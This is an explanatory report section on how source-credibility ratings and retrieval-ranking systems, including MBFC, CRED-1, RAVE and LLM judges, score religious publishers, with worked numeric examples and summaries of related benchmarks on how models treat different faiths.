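Despite its name, the first component also covers pseudoscience, and MBFC gives creationism as an example. A site that promotes pseudoscience scores at least 5 on this component, even if no fact-checker has ever found an error on it. At a weight of 0.40, a score of 5 adds 2.0 to the total, so a creationist site can be rated no higher than Mostly Factual even if it has perfect scores on everything else.

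MBFC then calculates a separate credibility rating out of 10. An outlet receives up to 4 points for its factual level, up to 3 for lack of bias, up to 2 for traffic and 1 for having existed for ten years. It loses 1 or 2 points if its country severely restricts the press. A score of 6 or more is rated High credibility, 3 to 5 Medium, and anything lower Low. Outlets that MBFC classifies as conspiracy or pseudoscience are automatically rated Low.

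Two of these components affect religious publishers in ways unrelated to accuracy. Social values make up 35% of the bias score, and exclusive promotion of "traditional or religious values, opposing liberal ideologies" is scored +10, the far right end of the scale. A publisher with +10 for social values and 0 for everything else gets a bias score of +3.5, which MBFC calls Right-Center, and loses one credibility point.

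Traffic matters more. Suppose two long-established religious publishers are both rated Right-Center and Mostly Factual, with a factual score of 3.0. The one with more than 3 million page views a month gets 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 7 points, or High credibility. The other, a seminary press with fewer than 250,000, gets 2 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 5, or Medium. A developer who admits only High sites would exclude the press because it has fewer readers. If the press is in a country that MBFC places in its lowest category of freedom, its score drops to 3.

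Audience size is a defensible signal of credibility for news, where popular outlets attract more scrutiny, but a poor one for a commentary that a denomination prints for its clergy. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) describes its ratings as structured human assessments of media outlets and asks researchers to use them within that scope. Each review covers at least ten headlines and five full news stories, but many seminary presses don't publish headlines or news stories.

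### How the ratings treat religious outlets

Media Bias/Fact Check's *Religious Advocacy Sources* lists 5Pillars as Mostly Factual, the Acton Institute as Mixed and the American Family Association as Low. A religious purpose therefore does not by itself determine a source's rating.

MBFC explains its ratings in reviews of individual outlets. Its reviews of Catholic outlets include *Vatican Radio/News*, on the Vatican's official broadcaster; *Catholic Online*, on a news site; and a *Daily Source Bias Check* (2023) on the website Aleteia. The Protestant outlets it has reviewed include *Got Questions (gotquestions.org)*, a ministry that answers readers' questions from the Bible; *Christian Apologetics & Research Ministry (CARM)*, which is Calvinist; and *Answers in Genesis*, which promotes "creation science". MBFC has also reviewed *IslamiCity*, a Muslim educational site, and *WikiIslam*, which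 began in 2006 as an anti-Islam wiki.

| Outlet | Factual reporting | Credibility | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vatican News | High | High | Proper sourcing, clean fact-check record |
| Aleteia | Mixed | Medium | Promotion of pseudoscience |
| Catholic Online | Mixed | Low | Conspiracy theories and pseudoscience |
| Got Questions | Low | Low | Literal interpretation of the Bible |
| CARM | Low | Low | "Non-scientific dogma" |
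| Answers in Genesis | Low | Low | Rejection of the scientific consensus on evolution |
| IslamiCity | Mixed | Medium | Some poor sources, "religious pseudoscience" |
| WikiIslam | Mixed | Medium | One-sided, mostly negative portrayal of Islam |

Several of these reviews predate the current scoring system, which Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) adopted in January 2025. Most of the reasons given in the reviews concern science, and they are good reasons when the claim being checked is scientific. A verifier checking the age of the earth should not rely on Got Questions, which according to MBFC denies evolution and human-caused global warming.

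The same rating is a mistake for the attributed claim "Got Questions teaches that the earth is young", because the ministry's own site is the best evidence for that claim. Its literal reading of the Bible also makes it a good source on how literalists read the Bible. The review's "failed fact checks" entry contains only the remark that the Bible "is not a factual document" and is not credible evidence on scientific questions, and lists no article that a fact-checker examined. That objection to using scripture as science has no bearing on whether the ministry reports its own doctrine accurately.

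Got Questions is an independent ministry, so it is weak evidence of what any particular denomination teaches. A low score would stop a verifier from using it as such evidence, but it would also block the site's proper uses. The verifier could still make the same mistake with a higher-rated site.

A site's fact-check record can matter little to its credibility rating. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) records no failed fact checks for either CARM or Vatican News, yet it gives CARM its lowest credibility rating and Vatican News its highest. CARM publishes arguments for its theology and against evolution, while Vatican News publishes journalism that cites news agencies and the World Health Organization, which suits MBFC's method much better. MBFC still describes a slight lean to the right in Vatican News's coverage of abortion and contraceptives. An official Catholic outlet could hardly avoid that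 lean on contraception without departing from *Humanae Vitae*.

IslamiCity and WikiIslam should worry a developer more than any other pair, because MBFC gives them the same two levels. A filter that uses only the levels would give a site on which Muslims explain Islamic teaching the same weight as one founded by opponents of Islam. MBFC's written reviews make the difference clear, but the data doesn't include them when a verifier imports the ratings as numbers.

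Reviewers also rate religious sites on a political scale. Huitsing (2024) rated the site Muslim Skeptic right-biased, partly for its conservative Islamic perspective. Huitsing also cited conspiracy theories and false claims, which would justify a low rating on their own. MBFC says that its scale primarily fits United States politics, and a strict opinion on Islamic law has no obvious place on it. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Aish.com*, a review of a Jewish site with an "Ask the Rabbi" service, lists the headline "5 Reasons Why the Western Wall is Holy" as an example of emotionally loaded language. That headline would be slanted in a newspaper but is an ordinary statement of belief on a religious site.

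### Merged lists and the question of agreement

Developers who want wider coverage often combine lists. In *CRED-1*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) merged OpenSources, a list of 825 domains that began as a media literacy project, with the Iffy Index, which has 2,040. The result is a free dataset of 2,672 domains for browser extensions that warn people about misinformation before they read it.

When the two sources disagree about a site, CRED-1 keeps the lower category. Each category has a base value: 0 for fake, 0.1 for conspiracy, 0.2 for unreliable, 0.3 for satire, 0.5 for mixed and 1 for reliable. The final score combines this value with the Iffy score, the number of fact-checked claims, and the site's popularity and age. The category's weight is 0.50 plus the weight of any missing signal. Only 67 of the 2,672 sites had any fact-checked claims, so the category's weight is at least 0.65 for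 nearly all sites.

If one list calls a site "mixed" and the other calls it "unreliable", the lower-category rule therefore reduces the site's score by about 0.65 × 0.3, or 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is sensible for a warning label, because a reader can ignore an unnecessary warning, but a verifier that uses the score to remove pages has no similar way to discount an unnecessarily low score.

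Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* converts many lists to a scale from 0 to 1 and merges them. It gives 0 to every domain on certain blocklists, including an Italian fact-checking project's blacklist of 233 sites, so a site listed for one kind of falsehood gets the same score as a site that invents everything.

Merging makes the sources appear to agree more than they do. Loth and colleagues treat the 193 domains that appear in both of their sources as independently corroborated. The overlap shows that two groups of compilers saw a problem with the same sites, but not that they agreed on how serious it was. The Iffy Index, moreover, is itself a selection of MBFC ratings. According to Hearing Voices' *Iffy Index of Unreliable Sources*, it contains sites that MBFC rates Low for credibility and classifies as questionable or as conspiracy and pseudoscience. Got Questions and CARM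 meet both conditions. A reviewer's objection to creationism can therefore become a general credibility score in a dataset that never mentions creationism.

Automated raters can reproduce the same judgements. In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) trained a system to rate 300 domains from their articles, using MBFC's levels as the correct answers. Its 95% accuracy in predicting the factual level therefore measures agreement with MBFC's opinion. Only 415 of the 25,141 articles, fewer than 2%, were about education or religion.

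NewsGuard and MBFC work separately and roughly agree on 5Pillars, which NewsGuard scores 87.5 out of 100 and MBFC places on the third-best of six levels. One news site is little evidence of broader agreement, though, and their ratings should diverge on sites that publish doctrine, because NewsGuard does not require an open advocacy site to separate news from opinion, whereas MBFC counts the site's religious values as bias.

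### Scoring by type of address

A developer can avoid human raters altogether and infer credibility from the web address. (Others ask a language model for a score, or borrow the list on which Wikipedia's editors record their opinions of sources.) Li and Zubiaga (2025), in *RAVE*, took this approach in a system that decides whether a sentence is checkable at all. RAVE searches the web for the people, places and other things that the sentence mentions, and it scores each search snippet:

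score = 0.6 × relevance + 0.4 × credibility

Relevance measures how close the snippet is in meaning to the sentence. Credibility depends on the type of domain.

| Type of domain | Credibility |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia, Reuters, BBC, Nature | 1.00 |
| Government (.gov) and educational (.edu) | 0.95 |
| Other universities and research institutes | 0.85 |
| Established news outlets | 0.75 |
| .org | 0.65 |
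| .com | 0.50 |
| Everything else | 0.40 |

For a sentence about Catholic teaching on contraception, the search might return the text of *Humanae Vitae* from vatican.va. Vatican City's .va domain fits none of the named types, so the page gets a credibility score of 0.40. With a relevance of 0.85, its combined score is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.67. A Wikipedia article with a relevance of only 0.60 scores 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 1.00 = 0.76. Even with perfect relevance, the encyclical would only tie, at 0.76. RAVE passes only the top three snippets to the language model that makes the decision, so three such articles could keep the encyclical out.

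The rule produces other odd results. RAVE gives the words "news", "times", "post" and "journal" as examples of news outlets. If it looks for those words in the address, vaticannews.va gets 0.75, and a news story about an encyclical outranks the encyclical. Whatever its tradition or doctrine, a seminary with a .edu address gets 0.95, the same as Harvard and more than Oxford, whose address ends in .ac.uk. Ali al-Sistani, one of the most widely followed Twelver jurists, publishes his rulings at sistani.org, which would get 0.65. Got Questions would get the same score because it also has a .org address, which anyone can register. RAVE therefore scores Got Questions well above vatican.va, although MBFC rates Got Questions far below the Vatican's broadcaster.

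A low score could do harm by keeping a doctrine from being checked, but it can't make RAVE declare the doctrine false, because RAVE does not label claims true or false. RAVE uses the credibility of each snippet to help determine whether good evidence exists. If the snippets about a small tradition all score 0.40, it may classify the sentence as uncheckable, and a system that uses RAVE as its first step would then never send the sentence to a verifier.

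Li and Zubiaga tested RAVE on tweets about Covid-19 and lines from political debates, neither of which has much to do with doctrine. The credibility scores are prominent in RAVE's design but improved its results very little. On the tweets, RAVE had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 85.7%, the same as a version that used the search engine's top three results. On the debates, RAVE scored 69.5% and the simpler version 69.1%. On this evidence, a developer who dropped the credibility scores for religious claims would lose very little performance.

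### The strongest case for weighting sources

Better support for source filters comes from health information, where bad pages can hurt people. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplied each document's relevance by a fixed value for its type of source. Peer-reviewed work got 0.95, government sources 0.90, established news 0.75, reports by organisations 0.70, blogs 0.50, user posts 0.40, sources of unknown type 0.35 and AI-generated text 0.30.

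The researchers tested the weighting on 120 health documents and ten queries about subjects such as vaccine safety and cancer screening. When documents were ranked by relevance alone, an average of 2.4 of the top five were on the right topic. The weighting raised this to 3.6, so precision at 5 rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The collection included ten documents that the researchers had written to mislead. Their share of the top five fell slightly, from 0.32 to 0.28. It fell for four queries, stayed the same for four and rose for two.

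The method greatly improves precision, takes little compute and is easy to inspect. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon acknowledge that they set the values by hand, ran no test of statistical significance and assigned all ten misleading documents to source types with low values. A publisher who passed off false content as peer-reviewed would escape the penalty.

A limit that matters more for religion is that the researchers judged documents' relevance by topic, not source. Weighting by source could therefore improve the results only because, in this collection, documents on the right topic tended to come from source types with high values. That is plausible in medicine, where journals and health agencies publish much of the best material. In a collection about Twelver prayer law, the most relevant documents would come from jurists' offices, and the table has no type for them.

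Because the system multiplies relevance by credibility, assigning a source the wrong type can greatly distort the ranking. If the system files the Vatican's copy of *Humanae Vitae* as "unknown", a relevance of 0.85 becomes 0.85 × 0.35 = 0.30. A news story with a relevance of 0.60 gets 0.45, and a blog post with a relevance of 0.60 ties with the encyclical at 0.30. If the system instead files the encyclical as an organisation's report, it gets 0.60 and ranks above both. The text and query don't change, so the ranking depends on the label someone chose for the publisher.

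Milder penalties would reduce this damage but would also remove most of the benefit. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon compared the normal values with more closely spaced ones on four queries. The normal values raised precision from 0.50 to 0.80, while the closely spaced ones raised it only to 0.55.

The system's optional learning step may not correct a source type's value that starts too low, because after each query it adjusts only the values of types that reached the top five. In the researchers' ten queries, "unknown" never reached the top five, and its value stayed at 0.35.

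The health experiment supports one kind of filter for religious questions. Giving low scores to forged fatwas, invented quotations from popes and machine-written devotional pages would help, as it does in medicine, because such pages are poor evidence of any tradition's teaching. The experiment does not support ranking a newspaper's account of a ruling above the ruling itself.

### Websites with no rating

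Many religious publishers have no rating at all, which is a separate problem from a low rating because no one has judged the site. Microsoft, which shows NewsGuard scores in a search tool for schools, tells users that an unrated site is not necessarily bad and may just have a small audience. It says NewsGuard covers the sites behind about 95% of the news and information that people share online in five Western countries. A fatwa service in Cairo or Qom could serve millions of people and still not be among those sites. MBFC reviews sites that users submit or that its own researchers come across, which favours popular and controversial sites.

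In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) put 100 claims about health, climate, American politics, the war in Ukraine and local affairs to four chat assistants and examined the pages that the answers cited. They took most credibility levels from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) and also counted government sites and research publications as credible. The credibility rate, the share of classified citations that were credible, ranged from 71% for GPT-5 to 86% for Perplexity, though newer systems have since overtaken both.

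The calculation excludes sites without a rating. If an answer about Islamic law cites three credible sites, one mixed site and four unrated fatwa services, its credibility rate is 3/4, or 75%. If the researchers had counted the fatwa services as not credible, the rate would be 3/8, or 37.5%. Excluding them is fairer, but the 75% covers only half of the sites the answer cited.

A second measure in the same study penalizes reliance on the fatwa services more heavily. The researchers split each answer into claims and calculated the share that credible pages support. If cited pages support all ten claims in an answer but four rest only on the fatwa services, the answer scores 60%, because the study's definition does not count those services as credible. Vykopal and colleagues observed a small cluster of answers that scored zero, which they traced to reliance on sites without MBFC ratings.

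Their results on local affairs suggest how large the effect can be. Cited pages supported 86% of GPT-5's health claims, and credible pages supported 82%. For local claims, in countries such as Kenya, Malta and Bulgaria, the figures were 83% and 64%. Pages with low ratings supported only 3% of the local claims, so most of the 19-point gap must come from pages with mixed ratings or none. The researchers attribute the gap to credible local information being harder to find. Raters may also have reviewed fewer of the outlets that publish it, and the figures are consistent with both explanations. The study didn't cover religious topics, but small religious communities are in much the same position as small countries.

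What happens to an unrated publisher therefore depends almost entirely on the system it meets.

| System | Fatwa service at a .org address | Seminary press at a .edu address |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist made from CRED-1 | Stays in | Stays in |
| List of sites with high ratings only | Excluded | Excluded |
| Credibility rate in the chat-assistant study | Left out of the count | Left out, or credible if classed as research |
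| RAVE | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Source-aware reranking | 0.35 if "unknown", 0.70 if an organisation's report | The same, or 0.95 if peer-reviewed |

The blocklist is the most lenient because CRED-1 lists almost only sites with known problems. Loth and colleagues tell users to treat an unlisted domain as being of unknown reliability. A large ministry that MBFC has reviewed may be on the blocklist, while a small one with the same beliefs passes because it is unlisted.

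Scoring systems would do better to give unclassified domains a default near the middle of the scale. In RAVE, the midpoint between 0.40 and 1.00 is 0.70. If unclassified domains got that instead of 0.40, the Vatican's copy of *Humanae Vitae* would score 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.79, just above the Wikipedia article's 0.76. A newly registered spam site would get the same 0.70 default, which may be too risky for questions about vaccines. But a low default does more harm on questions about what a church or a school of law teaches, because unrated sites hold much of the best evidence.

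## When a language model judges which sources are credible

A developer who finds no rating for a fatwa service can ask a language model for one, and the model will return a score for almost any web address. But the score comes without the published criteria and written reviews that let readers check a human rater's reasoning. It is based on a short prompt and whatever the model learned about the site in training.

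### DREAM's rating of cited websites

DREAM, a system by Ben Avraham and colleagues, uses a language model to grade the websites that a report cites, with a metric called Domain Authoritativeness. The system collects every address in the report, reduces each to its root domain (an article on nature.com becomes "nature.com") and removes duplicates. The language model then assesses each domain's institutional backing, historical reliability and editorial standards. It assigns the domain to a category, such as government, academic, news or commercial, and gives it a whole-number score from 1 to 10. The last column of the table is a guess at where some religious publishers might fall.

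| Band | Score | Examples in the rubric | Religious publishers that might fall there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitive authority | 9–10 | Government agencies, top academic institutions | A state fatwa office, a leading university's divinity school |
| High authority | 7–8 | Established news organisations | Vatican News |
| Moderate authority | 4–6 | General commercial sites | A denominational press that sells books |
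| Low authority | 1–3 | Social media, unverified blogs | A little-known jurist's personal site |

The report's score is the average rating of its domains, divided by 10:

DA = (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ) / (10 × n)

Here n is the number of different domains and each S is one domain's rating. Suppose a report on Twelver prayer law cites a jurist's office rated 3, an encyclopaedia rated 7, a newspaper rated 8 and a university rated 9. Its score is 27/40, or 0.68. Without the jurist's office, it would be 24/30, or 0.80.

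Ben Avraham and colleagues intend the metric to penalise weak domains "even if the content matches the claim". This is sensible for ordinary facts, since an anonymous post with the right unemployment rate is still a poor source for it. But the metric should not penalise a jurist's own page as a source for that jurist's rulings.

The researchers' test data show that a domain's reputation can be a poor guide to whether a particular claim is true. For the experiment with 15 pairs of true and false claims, they found a web page supporting each false claim. One, from Answers in Genesis, supports the claim that humans and dinosaurs lived at the same time, about 6,000 years ago. Another, from the US National Institutes of Health, supports the claim that habitual knuckle cracking can raise the risk of arthritis. A judge following the rubric would probably put the creationist site in the lowest band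 and the government agency in the highest, although the researchers class both claims as false.

The rubric has no band for religious authority, so the model has to decide how the rubric's general terms apply. Egypt's state fatwa office is a government body, which could earn it a 9. An independent council of jurists may have just as much standing among its followers. The model could give the council a 7 if it treats the membership as institutional backing, or a 3 if it finds no editorial policy. A denominational press looks like a commercial site even if a church approves every title. The rubric also doesn't specify whose opinion determines a source's reputation, so a site that millions of Twelver Muslims consult but English-language newspapers never mention could seem either eminent or obscure.

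Small communities face another difficulty because they often publish on shared platforms. If a seminary posts its official lectures on YouTube, reducing the address to its root domain gives the lectures YouTube's score, and the rubric places social media in the lowest band.

Ben Avraham and colleagues report no comparison of these domain scores with human ratings, but they repeated the evaluation with three judge models. On one set of queries, a research agent called Smolagents scored 9.44 out of 100 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, 13.30 with Kimi K2.5 and 60.72 with DeepSeek V3.2. Disagreement about credibility is probably not the main cause. A report that cites even one site can't score below 10, so an average of 9.44 means that some reports yielded no sites to rate. The judge model also extracts the citations, and the three models may have differed in what they counted as a citation.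 For LangChain, an agent that cites sources much more often, the scores ranged only from 84.63 to 86.32. Readers therefore can't tell from a low score alone whether a report's sources were disreputable or its citations were missing.

### Scoring statements instead of publishers

A model can also judge each statement separately and ignore who published it. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions whose answers combine facts from several documents. One model breaks every document into triples, which are short statements with a subject, a relation and an object. Another model judges whether the subject and object are real, then whether the relation between them holds, and gives the triple a credibility score from 0 to 10. The paper gives the example of a triple in which Albert Einstein is the first recipient, in 1921, of the Nobel Prize in Physics. Einstein and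 the prize are real, but the relation is false.

The system ranks triples by a weighted sum:

reliability = 0.4 × relevance + 0.6 × credibility

It then links the best ones into chains of reasoning and bases its answer on those chains. The researchers chose 0.4 after trying a range of values, because a higher weight on relevance let in more misinformation and a lower one excluded too much useful material.

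This approach removes the penalty for publishing on an obscure site, but it makes the verdict depend on what the model learned in training. Suppose a triple states that Twelver law permits combining the noon and afternoon prayers at any time. Its relevance is 0.9, but the model, trained mainly on Sunni law, rates its credibility 3 out of 10. With credibility rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the triple's reliability is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54. A triple stating that Muslims may combine prayers when travelling, with a relevance of 0.7 and a credibility of 10, gets 0.88.

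Language models are likely to have such gaps in their knowledge of religious law. *JaleesBench* (2026), a test of AI assistants as spiritual company, cites results from IslamicLegalBench, which covers seven schools of Islamic law. The best model answered 68% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 21%. Triples can also lose attributions, so the model has to score a ruling for truth without knowing whose ruling it is.

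Jiang and colleagues tested their system, ReliableRAG, on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. They added one document that a language model had written to mislead to the Wikipedia documents for each question. On the HotpotQA dataset, with a small Llama model writing the answers, a system with no defence gave the exact answer to 19.3% of questions. ReliableRAG reached 40.3% when a model supplied the credibility scores and 53.4% when the researchers supplied perfect scores (10 for Wikipedia material and 1 for planted material).

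The 13-point difference comes from the model's errors about credibility, and the perfect scores were in effect a source filter that treated Wikipedia as credible. A much simpler method, which discarded whole documents that the model scored low, reached 38.6%. ReliableRAG's lead over it was larger on the other two datasets, at 4.2 and 6.5 points. ReliableRAG clearly helps against planted falsehoods. Disagreement between two schools of law is a different problem, because both rulings are genuine and a high score for one is no reason to discard the other.

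### How closely models agree with human raters

Language models reproduce human ratings of news sites well when the site is very good or very bad. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, gave six models the homepage text of English-language news sites and asked whether each site was reliable, without defining "reliable". They compared the models' answers with NewsGuard's ratings for 2,286 sites. Each model gave the same label as NewsGuard to between 85% and 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable. The models made more mistakes about reliable sites. GPT-4o mini called 32% of them unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 35%, so a verifier that used either model as a filter would exclude about a third of the sites that NewsGuard considers reliable.

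A comparison with MBFC on 916 of the sites gave a similar result. Agreement was often above 90% for sites that MBFC rated High or Low in credibility, but GPT-4o mini called 75% of the Medium sites unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 77%. MBFC rates Aleteia and IslamiCity Medium. If these models treated religious sites as they treated news sites, they would exclude most of those rated Medium.

In equal samples of sites from each political orientation, Loru and colleagues also found that the models wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. The researchers attribute this to training text in which extremist language and misinformation tend to occur together, rather than to a partisan preference. Conservative religious publishers share some vocabulary with right-leaning news outlets, so the models could wrongly reject them for the same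 reason, but the researchers did not test this.

The models did almost as well without seeing the sites. Gemini 1.5 Flash had an F1 score of 0.78 with only the web address and 0.86 with the homepage, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79. The models must therefore have relied heavily on what they had learned about each outlet or on clues in its name. DREAM's judge also rates whole domains by reputation, which should work much better for a national newspaper than for a seminary that few people have written about in English. All six models are now well behind the best systems, and newer ones may make fewer errors.

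Close agreement with human raters would not solve the problem for religious sources, because a model that copied MBFC's ratings perfectly would also copy its Low ratings for Got Questions and CARM. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), which examines how models that process both images and text judge eight news outlets, uses MBFC for comparison but calls its ratings contested and centred on the English-speaking world. It rightly treats agreement with them as a match with one professional standard, not as proof that an outlet deserves its rating.

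### Which source a model believes when sources conflict

A model can favour some sources even when no one asks it to rate them. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured this in 13 open-weight models. They wrote 7,440 pairs of tables about invented people, places and organisations, so that the models couldn't rely on prior knowledge. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between them.

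The researchers first recorded the probability that the model chose table A when neither table had a source. They then attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media user and measured the change:

source preference = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

If the model's probability of choosing A rises from 0.50 to 0.70 when A comes from a government agency and B from a private individual, the preference for the agency is +0.20. The researchers presented every pair in both orders so that a tendency to choose the first table would not distort the result.

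Overall, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both government agencies and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Academic titles had only a weak effect. The experiment included no religious sources, so it is unclear whether a model would treat a ruling by Ali al-Sistani as coming from a private individual or an institution.

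Models could reverse these preferences when the less credible source's version appeared more than once. A search on Muslim prayer may return one page from a jurist's office with the Twelver ruling and a dozen guides that repeat the majority rule. The model could then choose the majority rule even if it rates the jurist's office as the better source. Schuster and colleagues developed extra training that reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original source preferences. This training would help the jurist's page only if the model already preferred that page to the guides.

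A model's stated preferences among sources do not reliably predict its choices. Schuster and colleagues compared the two in 195 combinations of model and source type. In 139, the stated preference had the same direction as the choices but was significantly stronger. In 38, or 19%, it had the opposite direction. Even if a model answers that it trusts seminaries, a developer should still test how it handles their pages.

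*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) extends the concern to real-world sources. In its experiments, source preferences varied by model and situation, sometimes completely outweighed the content, and often persisted when prompts told the model to behave differently. Telling a judge model to "treat religious publishers fairly" may therefore have little effect.

### Whether models treat faiths alike

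The best recent evidence on how models treat different religions comes from the AllFaith Benchmark, which a consortium based at Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities released in May 2026. Its papers measure the answers models give to users, not the ratings they give to sources.

Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, tested whether models mention religion when people would expect them to. They asked 1,125 US adults to read ten questions each, on subjects such as grief, honesty and marriage, and rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders. This produced 11,250 ratings of 343 questions. The researchers then put 150 of the questions to 27 models. On average, 8.4% of the answers contained any mention of religion.

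That figure exaggerates the general gap, because the researchers chose the 150 questions on which models and people differed most. Across all 343 questions, human expectations and model behaviour correlated weakly, at 0.257. Wingate and colleagues also acknowledge that the two scales measure different things. The paper ranks grief and happiness among the subjects that prompt the most mentions of religion in one passage, and among those that prompt the fewest in another.

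One example raises a question about the standard itself. People often expected an answer to "How old is the universe?" to mention religion, but GPT-5.4 gave only the scientific estimate of 13.8 billion years. The model used evidence to answer a factual question, and leaving out creation stories did not make its answer less accurate. The omission would have mattered if the user had asked what Genesis or a particular church teaches.

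The consortium's other paper, *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026), compares faiths directly. It gave 20 models messages from a simulated user who had belonged to one religion all their life and now felt drawn to another. The 14 categories, which included atheism and agnosticism, formed 182 ordered pairs, giving 3,640 responses across the 20 models. GPT-5.4 scored each response from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). Six people scored a sample of 28 responses, and their consensus agreed closely with GPT-5.4's scores, with a coefficient of 0.90 out of 1.

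For each religion, the researchers subtracted the average score for leaving it from the average score for joining it. The difference was most favourable for Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism, and least favourable for Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. Models discouraged people from joining the Jehovah's Witnesses and encouraged them to leave, but supported moves both into and out of atheism and agnosticism. The odds that a model would favour leaving were 58% higher for Jehovah's Witnesses than for Catholicism, and the odds that it would favour joining were 67% lower.

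The models often disagreed. For nine of the 14 categories, at most three-quarters of the models agreed on the direction of preference. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured Buddhism, while GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 strongly disfavoured it. The religions in the question accounted for 30.2% of the variation in scores, the choice of model for 14.8%, and the interaction between religions and model for 21.1%.

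Israelsen and colleagues do not conclude that the differences are bias. Religions differ in how they receive converts and in how hard it is to leave, and good advice should reflect that. When the simulated user considered leaving Judaism for the Jehovah's Witnesses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned of failed prophecies and serious psychological harm to those who leave. Someone could defend that advice and still regard the Jehovah's Witnesses' own website as the best evidence of what they teach. A model might also judge the two separately, or its negative assessment of the organisation might lower its score for the site.

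None of these studies tested which it does. *FaithfulBench* (2026), which examines whether AI advice upholds a user's professed faith, and *JaleesBench* both review earlier work on religion in language models. The benchmarks they describe cover what models know about a tradition, whether they mention religion and what advice they give, but not how they rate religious sources. The AllFaith results are a reason to test whether models rate denominations unequally, but they are not evidence that they do.

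With few changes, Schuster and colleagues' method could directly test whether a language model trusts some denominations less than others to report their own decisions. A researcher could invent a church council and write two conflicting accounts of its decision, one attributed to the church's own press and the other to a newspaper, then change only the church's tradition, for example from Catholic to Jehovah's Witness. A second version, with accounts of an earthquake instead of the council's decision, would show whether any distrust extends to ordinary facts.

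## The labels "primary", "self-published" and "partisan"

A developer can also filter sources by label instead of by score, such as by telling a judging model to distrust anything "primary", "self-published" or "partisan". A fatwa service could receive all three labels. Each label describes a different weakness and calls for a different precaution.

A primary source is itself the thing under discussion, such as a scripture or a ruling. Readers may misunderstand it, so a careful writer quotes it exactly and looks for a competent interpreter if its meaning is in doubt. A self-published source had no independent editor to catch its mistakes, so the writer checks what its author knows about the subject. A partisan source has a stake in what its readers believe. It may be accurate but selective, so the writer attributes its statements and compares them with other accounts.

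The labels can occur separately or together.

| Source and what it is used for | Primary | Self-published | Partisan |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Humanae Vitae*, for Catholic teaching on contraception | Yes | Arguably, since the Vatican publishes its own documents | Yes |
| A medieval law manual in a university press edition, for its author's rulings | Yes | No | No |
| A retired professor's blog, for the history of Hanafi law | No | Yes | Not necessarily |
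| A magazine's edited exposé, for the finances of a new religious movement | No | No | Possibly |

A statement can carry any of these labels and still be true, and the labels give the least reason for doubt when a source states its own position. If a jurist's office announces that its jurist permits combining the noon and afternoon prayers, the announcement needs little interpretation, and no outside editor knows the ruling better than the office does. The office has a stake in whether Muslims accept the ruling, but that gives it no obvious reason to misreport it. Conflicts of interest may matter more when insiders describe their tradition's history or its critics.

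### Wikipedia's rules on sources

English Wikipedia is a good example of the labels in use, because its volunteer editors publish their rules and researchers reuse their source ratings.

Wikipedia's "no original research" policy bars editors from publishing their own analysis. It classes religious scripture as a primary source, along with diaries, census results, trial records and novels. Editors may use these sources, with care, only for plain descriptions that any educated person could check against the text without specialist knowledge. Any interpretation needs a secondary source, one that analyses the primary source from at least one step away.

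Under the same policy, editors who want to report what a document contains should usually cite the document itself, not someone else's summary of it. An editor describing the contents of *Humanae Vitae* should therefore prefer the encyclical to a newspaper's account of it. The domain scores in Li and Zubiaga's RAVE favour the opposite order, ranking the Vatican's website below established news outlets.

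Wikipedia's rules on self-publication are part of its verifiability policy, which requires a citation for every quotation and for anything readers are likely to challenge. Editors generally avoid self-published work unless its author is a recognised expert. They may also cite even a poor source for statements about itself, as long as the statements are not unduly self-serving, make no claims about other people, and there is no reasonable doubt about who wrote them.

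A seminary's website could thus support the sentence "the seminary teaches infant baptism", but not "the seminary gives the finest theological education in the country" or "the seminary's nearest rival has abandoned the creed". The exception holds even for sources that editors otherwise reject. Editors formally discouraged use of the British tabloid The Sun in 2019, but still allow it for uncontroversial descriptions of itself.

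Whether a doctrinal claim is "uncontroversial" can depend on whether it is attributed. Hardly anyone disputes that the Catholic Church teaches that contraception is wrong, but millions of people dispute the teaching itself. An editor who applies the test to the attributed claim will accept the Church's own documents, but may reject them if they apply it to the unattributed claim. The exception therefore works for doctrine only if editors distinguish the two claims.

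### Religious entries in the source list

Wikipedia editors record the outcomes of recurring arguments about sources in the perennial sources list, which gives each source a rating and a short explanatory note. The ratings are generally reliable, no consensus, generally unreliable, deprecated and blacklisted. Editors discourage nearly all use of deprecated sources, and the software blocks links to blacklisted ones unless someone grants an exception. The entries in the table come from two parts of the list, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources/2* and *Reliable sources/Perennial sources/7*, as they stood on 28 June 2025.

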